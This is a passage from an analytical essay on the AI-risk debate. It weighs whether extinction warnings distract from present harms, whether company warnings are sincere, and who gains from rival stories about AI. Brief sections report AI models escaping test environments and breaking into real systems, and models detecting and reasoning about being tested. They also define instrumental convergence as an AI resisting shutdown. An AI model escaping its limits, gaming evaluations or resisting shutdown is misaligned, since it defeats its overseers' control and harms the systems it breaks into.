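A more basic limit of the experiments is that someone filling in a rating scale can worry about everything at once, while the critics are concerned about attention that people have to divide. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their test of distraction uses the ratings. Participants also answered after reading only five headlines, and years of coverage might affect them differently. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*,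 saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The result still counts against the simplest form of the argument. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, welcomed the paper and wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought that campaigners focused on present harms and those focused on extinction had often helped each other in Washington, although they generally refused to work together.

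Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read, so they could not test what editors, foundations and legislators do. For example, an editor may drop a story about biased software to run one about extinction, and then readers never get the chance to worry about the bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, also treats funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

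### Headlines, searches and grants

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined how news organisations in 27 countries covered harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to find 16,312 English-language articles that described such harm and to sort the harms into categories. Half of the articles mentioned harm to society, mostly lost jobs and political deception, and a third mentioned legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7 percent mentioned existential risk, with a higher share in right-wing outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-wing ones (6.8 percent).

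Extinction appeared in only one article out of fourteen, so it probably did not displace coverage of other topics. But that figure is an average over almost three years, and could hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when extinction dominated the news. Environmental damage, one of the harms that worry the critics, appeared in less than 2 percent of the articles. Concentrated power, another of those harms, is missing from the results because the language model was too poor at recognising it.

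The most direct attempt to find out whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms dates from late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The author considered new policies, Google searches, the critics' followers on Twitter, grants to the critics' organisations, and whether climate change had distracted environmentalists from problems such as air pollution. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on this work for much of its evidence.

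After interest in existential risk surged that spring, searches for most of the critics and their organisations stayed level or rose. In a statistical model that tried to control for general interest in AI, a large rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a modest fall in searches about copyright and a modest rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author called this weak evidence because a factor missing from the model could have affected several of these searches at once.

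Several critics, including Whittaker and Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster during or just after the surge. This may not have helped their cause much, because people who followed Bender for her attacks on the extinction story were not necessarily interested in present harms such as wage theft.

The grants are more informative because a funder can't give the same money to two groups. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the surge, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

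Larger sums followed in November 2023, when ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without saying over how many years. In October 2025 ten foundations committed $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the programme as giving people a stake in the technology's future. DAIR and the AI Now Institute received $500,000 each in the first round, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The programme also funds journalism, education and the arts, so groups like these will get only part of the $500 million.

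These figures rule out a collapse in funding for work on present harms. They can't show whether that work would have received more if nobody had talked about extinction, because the AI boom gave foundations a reason to spend more on every aspect of AI. Work on extinction and work on present harms also have partly different donors. Without Yudkowsky's essays, Jaan Tallinn would probably not have given the same money to groups that study wage theft. Interviews with foundation staff about the applications they rejected would be a better test than the totals.

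### What lawmakers spent their time on

The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round-table discussions on risk concerned dangers related to extinction, and only one concerned democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since a climate summit concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. But prime ministers and company heads do not usually attend those other bodies' meetings on present harms.

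*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them. The article adds that both sides of the argument tend to overlook poorer countries, where disinformation may already be doing more damage.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, does not fit the distraction argument. It set reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which set back efforts to address both future and present harms.

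In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. The table shows how many documents mention each of several risks.

| Risk | Documents | Share of 684 |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% |
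| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence | 130 | 19% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 3% |

Privacy, surveillance and discrimination all appear in the documents far more often than machines that pursue their own goals. The critics are right that concentrated power and the quality of jobs get little attention, but 38 documents about rogue machines are unlikely to be the reason. Security takes up much more of the government's time. Warnings of catastrophe may have contributed to some of that focus on security, and to the 123 documents on dangerous capabilities, so counting only the 38 probably understates the influence of those warnings. The count also ends before the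 company warnings of September 2026.

State legislatures show a similar balance. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 210 state bills that could affect private companies. About 8 percent dealt with AI safety or the most advanced models, and 21 percent with employment and high-risk automated decisions. The amount of lawmaking is not fixed either. According to MultiState's tracker of state bills, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and 1,200 in 2025. But only about 9 percent of the bills that Gluck and colleagues followed had become law by October 2025, so bills may still compete for votes and committee time.

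Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes the "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed the leading one in 2024 and drastically cut it back in 2026. This would be strong evidence of distraction if laws about extinction had taken their place, but hardly any of the 109 AI laws that states had enacted by July 2026 dealt with the most advanced models, while 14 regulated companion chatbots.

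Business opposition and federal pressure better explain which AI laws states passed than stories of extinction do. Gluck and colleagues report that businesses and free-market groups fought broad laws like Colorado's by warning that they would stifle innovation and make America less competitive. Brennen suspects that federal pressure also influenced what states passed. Trump's December 2025 order threatened state AI laws but made exceptions for child safety and data centres, and states then legislated heavily on both.

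Distraction is more plausible when legislators draft a single law. If Congress passed OpenAI's federal plan, with its narrow definition of safety, legislators might feel that they had dealt with AI. Nobody can check this yet, because Congress has not passed the plan.

### When two dangers compete

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into a series of claims. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy, allow companies to steer debate towards the future, and lead politicians to do the same. Together these effects are supposed to draw effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

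Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru and Bender attacked. Yudkowsky's warnings helped DeepMind find its first investors, so the paper is also too quick to say there is no evidence that fear of AI increased investment in AI. But its last question is a good one, because more money for AI companies does not by itself mean less work on bias.

Concerns about extinction and present harms compete when they need different remedies and the same people must choose between them. Removing prejudiced text from a model's training data may make its answers fairer, but would do little to stop a capable system from pursuing a goal nobody intended. The concerns support each other when one measure addresses both. Outside testers with proper access to a model can look for both discrimination and attempts to escape control, and a regulator with the staff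 to investigate one kind of failure can learn to investigate another.

Even clear evidence that extinction stories distract from present harms would not show that the danger is imaginary. Calling these stories a distraction assumes that they deserve less attention than they get, which depends on how likely extinction is. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, taking some money from research on bias to study that risk might be the right decision, but if the chance is negligible, even a small grant is wasted. Hanna and Bender argue that the danger is a fantasy because they think language models understand nothing. That claim needs separate evidence, because counting grants or headlines doesn't test it.

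The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, wrote *Big bang, low bar* (2024) in reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks the critics need a great deal of evidence, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial flying, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk to accept from AI. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average. Price wants the same community of experts to work on both present harms and future risks, partly because decisions about today's systems will limit what people can do about later ones.

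His rule explains why a government should not ignore a small chance of extinction, but not how much it should spend, which also depends on whether the money would reduce the danger. El Louadi puts the chance of doing anything useful about a misaligned superintelligence close to zero, because no such machine exists to study. If that were right, spending the money on present harms would make sense even if the danger were real. The argument was stronger in November 2025, when El Louadi made it, than after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Researchers can now study actual failures of control in systems that people already use.

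## Do the people who warn believe it, and does their motive matter?

Critics have called the AI companies' warnings a sales pitch, a bid for favourable rules and a distraction. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, calls all three accusations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which he published a month after the September warnings. He gives three reasons:

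1. Experts outside the big AI companies are just as worried as those inside.
2. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
3. The alleged plots would be extremely foolish.

Alexander is not neutral, since he belongs to the rationalist movement and wrote "AI 2027" with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he cites as a witness. But most of his evidence is public, so readers can check it.

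### Are outsiders just as worried?

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Seventy-two percent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

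These estimates cover both extinction and "disempowerment," which could mean that machines enslave people, or that people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important.

The wording also affects the answers. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to different researchers. The median answer was 5 percent when the question asked how likely AI advances were to cause such a disaster, and 10 percent when it asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Many researchers apparently had no settled figure in mind.

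Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it. In 2023 AI Impacts received replies from 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers it reached, or 15 percent. In a forum thread about *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. If 100 out of 400 researchers were worried, and 30 percent of them replied but only 10 percent of the other 300 did, each group would send 30 replies. Half the replies would then come from worried researchers, who would make up only a quarter of the field.

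A bias that large is unlikely, because AI Impacts told researchers little about the questions before they agreed to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also notes that another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4 percent. Even if only a quarter of the field were worried, that would still be a lot of experts.

Self-selection can have a much bigger effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a similar question before hearing the speakers. That was ten times the researchers' median in 2023, though the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

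The AI Impacts figures also don't compare company employees with academics, and Alexander would need that comparison to show that the two groups are equally worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives him some support with a list of well-known people's estimates. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is close to the estimates of two outsiders, Yoshua Bengio (20 percent) and Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20 percent). But many of the people on the list are famous for their views on this subject.

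Hinton and Bengio are Alexander's strongest examples. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton left Google after ten years and began warning the public, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, started to campaign too. Neither had an obvious reason to want people to think his life's work might destroy humanity.

Alexander adds in brackets that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. This hints that money explains LeCun's opinion, but Alexander rejects that kind of inference when critics make it about Amodei. LeCun mocked the warnings for years before he founded that company, although he was working for Meta at the time.

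Recent opinion seems to be moving toward Alexander's view. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Knowing how to build AI does not make researchers experts on whether people will lose control of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a machine will try to stay switched on and gather resources whatever its goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Learning the arguments may have worried the others, or people already worried may have looked for the arguments.

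### What Amodei said before Anthropic existed

In October 2013 Amodei joined Yudkowsky and others in a debate about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. The transcript is 62 pages long. Amodei was not working in the technology industry then, and OpenAI opened two years later.

In July 2017, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety to be first, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

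This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fear, or his plan for competitors to agree on a slower pace, to help Anthropic's share sale. The plan could still do harm, because a cartel would cost customers money even if its founders were sincere.

Alexander's point is weaker for Sam Altman, whose 2015 blog post about the danger came only ten months before OpenAI opened.

#### How investors can choose a sincere believer

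A belief can be sincere and still owe its influence to money. Imagine three AI researchers in 2015. Ana thinks AI is harmless, Ben thinks nobody should build it, and Cara thinks it is so dangerous that a careful company must build it first. Ben won't start a company. Ana might, but she will struggle to attract donors and engineers who worry about safety. Cara can attract both them and ordinary investors, so ten years later she runs a leading AI company. She has never lied or changed her mind, but investors and recruits have given her views far more influence than Ben's.

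This kind of selection could explain why the heads of AI companies tend to think their own company should be among the leaders. Amodei's record from 2013 shows that he feared superintelligence, but not that Anthropic makes the world safer by building powerful AI, which is the part of his story that investors need. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow down.

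Another drawback of such early warnings is that Amodei could not have based his views in 2013 on the behaviour of systems that did not yet exist. He and others relied on general arguments about intelligent machines. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts put the chance that superhuman AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. OpenAI and Anthropic can't have created that worry, but the experts also relied on general arguments and were guessing about a technology that nobody had built.

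### Would the plots be foolish?

Some of the record supports Alexander. Warnings of extinction invite strict regulation, and the companies have mostly lobbied with calmer stories. People who warn about AI also attack one another, which would be strange if they were running a joint publicity campaign. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared Anthropic unsafe just before its stock market debut. On the day of the debut, over 100 people protested outside its offices, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them.

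But companies sometimes try foolish plans, so the foolishness of a plot is only modest evidence that it didn't happen. Alexander also argues against a conspiracy, but more careful critics such as Serazio don't claim there was one, so proving that Amodei is sincere would not refute them.

### What the warners gave up

Anyone can say that AI is terrifying, so a costly signal is better evidence of sincerity than words are. A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. The sacrifice that matters is the one the person expected when deciding to act.

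Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI soon dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares, after journalists reported it. Kokotajlo did not know this would happen when he refused, so his decision is still good evidence that he was sincere.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. In his interview with Mills, he said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning was about all the leading companies and could have lowered the value of those shares too. He did gain fame, but someone who mainly wanted money would probably have waited two more months.

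Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety, and that he gave up his shares because he feared competition would lead people to cut corners later. His sacrifice is also not evidence that Amodei is sincere, since Amodei did not make it.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a sacrifice by Anthropic itself. According to the company's statement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until January to improve alignment and make the finished model harder to steal. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Some news reports said, less specifically, that Anthropic was holding back the model. The statement said that no safety incident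 had caused the delay.

Anthropic was therefore not holding back a finished next-generation model. But in the same essay, Amodei described two other delays. The company had paused the general release of some new models until it could better detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him calling such delays "costly".

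Amodei argued that a six-week delay is long when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind and keeps working at full speed, the delay cuts Anthropic's lead in half. But OpenAI had paused some of its own training that autumn, so Anthropic's lead may have shrunk by less.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the delay. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its share sale, that would be a paper gain of about $105 billion. If investors reward caution this generously, an insincere company might announce the same delay. However, investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption. Amodei also couldn't have been sure that the shares would rise.

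Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the delay. Announcing the delay before the share sale would have been riskier.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend several weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to the transfer of researchers to safety work, which is harder to fake. According to Nolan, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

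Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company in the short term, but sometimes doesn't.

#### Can someone believe the warning and keep building?

Dearnaley also uses numbers to illustrate the companies' usual reason for not stopping alone, that a less careful firm would take the lead. Suppose Amodei thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60 percent if a less careful company does. If he expects others to carry on, then by his estimate stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

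The reasoning is valid, but it depends on Amodei's view that his company is much safer than its rivals. Almost every founder would like to believe that, and he has a fortune at stake. The reasoning also assumes that his rivals would go just as fast without him. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence pushes other companies to race too. If its presence lowered everyone's chances from 85 percent to 80, say, the comparison with 60 would leave out part of the harm.

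### When a motive counts as evidence

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A householder would commit it by deciding that a roof must be sound just because the roofer who warned about it wants work.

Readers can still reasonably ask about motives when a claim rests on someone's word. Anyone can examine the steps of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't matter who repeats it. But when Amodei warns that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, he is drawing partly on experience with models that outsiders can't study, so readers have to consider whether he would say the same thing if it weren't true.

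Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose you start by thinking there is a 0.2 chance that AI poses a serious danger. You then hear a warning from someone who would give it with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, because warnings are good for business. Your new estimate should be:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 = 0.27

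This example has 1,000 possible worlds, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The table shows the number of worlds in which each of three people would give a warning. All the numbers are invented.

| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Dangerous worlds with a warning | Safe worlds with a warning | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
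| Someone who gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 180 | 480 | 0.27 |
| Someone with little to gain | 0.9 | 0.2 | 180 | 160 | 0.53 |
| Someone who loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 0.71 |

People who stand to lose by giving a warning often keep quiet even when the danger is real, but they almost never raise a false alarm. A resignation like Coxon's should therefore carry more weight than an essay by a chief executive.

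A selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. If someone would give the warning with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger were real, your estimate of the probability of danger should stay at 0.2. Disliking the speaker is no reason to lower it. Silence from someone who gains by warning would be more reassuring. With the numbers in the top row, that person would stay silent in 20 of the dangerous worlds and 320 of the safe ones, so your estimate should fall to 0.06.

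Most of the argument about Anthropic is over how likely the company would be to give these warnings if AI were safe. Serazio and Seymour would say the probability is high, because they think doom sells, while Alexander would say it is low. The evidence that warnings bring in customers or protective laws is weak, which favours a lower probability than the critics assume. But it shouldn't be close to zero even for a perfectly honest company, because honest people make mistakes. Amodei's record from 2013 makes lying less likely but does little to rule out error.

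In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated its speed, while most other people had underestimated it. Even superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did badly. These results are a reason not to dismiss everything company leaders say as hype. They are much weaker support for those leaders' estimates of extinction risk, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people can control it.

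### Why ten warnings may count as one

Two independent warnings are much stronger evidence of danger than one. Suppose two people with little to gain, like the one in the middle row of the table, study AI separately. Both would warn in 162 of the 200 dangerous worlds and in only 32 of the 800 safe ones, so the second warning raises the chance of danger from 0.53 to 0.84. If the second person merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 0.53.

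Many of the best-known people who warn about AI have close ties to one another. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which gives away a Facebook co-founder's fortune, granted OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI Impacts. Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky probably influenced one another's estimates, though none of this suggests that anyone lied. Alexander counts Christiano and Kokotajlo separately from the companies because they left OpenAI, but people can leave a company and keep the ideas they shared with colleagues there.

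These ties may also have discouraged criticism. According to the essay *What just happened?*, people who worried about AI safety rarely challenged the leading companies until recently.

Hinton and Bengio add more because they came to the subject through decades of academic research. They are old colleagues and may have influenced each other, but LeCun has known both for as long and still disagrees. The researchers who answered AI Impacts are probably more independent still. If most of them know as little about safety theory as the 111 experts did, they can't simply be repeating Yudkowsky, but their estimates may also be less informed.

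### Testing the machines instead of the speakers

Evidence about AI systems themselves can outweigh many warnings. The strongest warning in the table leaves 100 dangerous worlds and 40 safe ones. Suppose researchers then run a thorough test that a safe AI system passes 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one only 5 percent. If the system passes, 5 dangerous worlds and 36 safe ones remain, and the chance of danger drops from 0.71 to 0.12. If it fails, the chance rises to 0.96.

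Current tests may not be very good. Coxon told Mills that models now detect when people are testing them and reason about it. If a dangerous system could pass 60 percent of the time by behaving well during the test, a pass would lower the chance of danger only to 63 percent.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that people who predict catastrophe offer no standard argument that an opponent could answer. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest too, but it is fair to ask what evidence would prove a prediction wrong. Johnson reports that in the summer after their essay, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments, and some broke into real computer systems while pursuing an objective. These events disproved any prediction that AI systems would stay within the limits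 their developers set.

The escapes are better evidence of poor control than of coming extinction, since breaking into a server is far easier than defeating humanity. Researchers could learn more by measuring how often models escape, whether better training reduces the rate, and whether more capable models hide their attempts better. Much of the data belongs to the companies, but Anthropic has now given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its employees', according to Johnson. If these evaluators can publish what they find, including results that embarrass Anthropic, the public will have less need to guess at Amodei's motives.

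## Who gains from the rival stories about AI?

In the AI debate, critics have most questioned the motives of company leaders who warn of catastrophe. People who tell other stories about AI also have money or careers at stake, some of them far more than a typical safety researcher.

### The race with China

In the race story, the country that builds the most powerful AI first will dominate the world, so the United States must not let China overtake it. American companies have used this story to ask for very different things.

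In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies could not use copyrighted work. That October it warned of an "electron gap", because China had added about eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. It asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

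Anthropic uses the story of a race with China to ask for restrictions on China. In a July 2026 statement about a political donation, Anthropic (2026) called the lead of America and its allies "tenuous" and supported tighter export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia loses sales under such controls. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, opposed them and also appealed to the race. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China would win, a prediction he softened within hours, and complained that American companies might face fifty sets of state rules while China subsidised electricity for its own.

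People who believe in the race can therefore use it to argue for selling China either fewer chips or more, and each company recommends the policy that suits its business. The race can still be real, and the Chinese government did announce in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. A superintelligence controlled by a repressive government would be dangerous no matter who profited from saying so.

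Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes other countries look like enemies and careful discussion seem optional. In a real race, they argued, developers might neglect safety and the risk of armed conflict would grow. Even winning could be dangerous, since it might give one group enormous power.

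Their argument is theoretical, and China's 2017 plan shows that its government didn't need American rhetoric to start competing. But a country can want to lead in AI without rushing to build superintelligence, and Americans who insist that China is already rushing to build it could help push China into doing so.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

Aschenbrenner told the best-known version of the race story in "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay published in June 2024, soon after he left OpenAI. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that superintelligence would follow quickly. He predicted that companies would need trillion-dollar computing clusters and that electricity would run short. He accused AI laboratories of handing their secrets to China through poor security, and expected the US government to take charge of a project like the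 one that built the atomic bomb. He argued that a comfortable lead would give America time to make its systems safe.

That same month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was starting an investment firm. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. He named his hedge fund after the essay, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (Garfinkle, 2025).

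The fund invested in companies that supply what the essay said would be scarce. In March 2026 Fortune reported that its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it had also invested in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. American funds don't have to publish their bets against companies, so this was only a partial record of the fund's positions.

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported that Aschenbrenner also borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of the fund's own capital. When AI shares fell in July 2026, his banks demanded more collateral. He sold shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger investment firm, then bought most of his listed shares at more than 10 percent below the market price. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sent subpoenas to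 banks about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, point out that such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is the target of an investigation.

Reports of the fund's size before the crisis range from over $20 billion to $45 billion. Roytburg writes that it lost 67 percent in July and had $10 billion left, which suggests it began the month with about $30 billion.

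Investors who had been in the fund since the start of the year were still up 88.5 percent at the end of September, despite the third-quarter loss, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The fund must therefore have grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that in November the fund managed more than $10 billion, about half of it in Anthropic shares, and that Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with borrowed money.

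An investor who publishes reasons to buy certain shares gains if readers buy them too. Aschenbrenner also has a stake in Anthropic, so he gains if the company succeeds, and his wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to its CEO, Dario Amodei.

Aschenbrenner's best defence is that he risked money on his forecasts, and some of them came true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his essay's predictions, notes that buyers of large gas turbines now wait up to six years for delivery, and that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for one planned data centre. But these successes concern the demand for electricity, and are little evidence of whether anyone is about to build superintelligence or whether China will steal the secret of it.

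### Promises of abundance

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Sam Altman went further in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), announcing that "the takeoff has started". He expected robots that could do real work by 2027, and plentiful intelligence and energy in the 2030s. If progress on this scale is certain, investors only have to decide whether to share in the profits.

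Altman connected the promise to money more openly in a later post, "Abundant Intelligence". He suggested that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer. The day before the post, Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Altman also wrote that more computing power was the key to more revenue, and that he would explain later in the year how OpenAI would pay for the computing power.

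The post may have been meant for the lenders and other investors that OpenAI still needed. It can't have persuaded Nvidia, which had already announced the deal and expected OpenAI to spend much of the money on its chips. Researchers would have to see what the other investors wrote to one another before they agreed to know whether it persuaded them.

Amodei wrote that he had mostly avoided describing AI's benefits because companies that do so can sound like propagandists, but that people need hope as well as fear. Company leaders have a fairly good record of forecasting AI progress, which supports their optimism about capabilities but doesn't show whether Amodei's prediction of doubled lifespans is right.

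People who want stricter rules tell this story too. In its July statement, Anthropic promises "a century of progress in a decade" and argues that people will enjoy the benefits only if governments control the risks first.

### The chip seller's reassurance

In January 2026 Huang complained on the podcast *No Priors* that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, he hinted that fear of AI hacking was creating a market for new security products. Zhou reports that he asked, "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" Four days later he took a call on stage from President Trump, who said the danger was a hoax. Huang thanked him for seeing through the trick.

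Nvidia had just announced quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centres. That is nearly $1 billion a day from the business that a slowdown in AI would hurt most. Huang also benefits from a different kind of fear, since companies buy more chips when they worry about falling behind competitors.

On the podcast he argued that pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. This is reasonable, because better monitoring needs money and computing power. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), he also told AI companies to "run as fast as you can", and to hold back a product until they know it is safe instead of asking for regulation. That advice would not have prevented the break-ins of July 2026, because some of the models escaped during testing, before they went on sale.

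### Campaign money on both sides

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) described Leading the Future as a counterweight to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had argued for regulation. Two former members of Congress responded with a rival network, Public First, which supports stronger safeguards.

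| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $80.8 million | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
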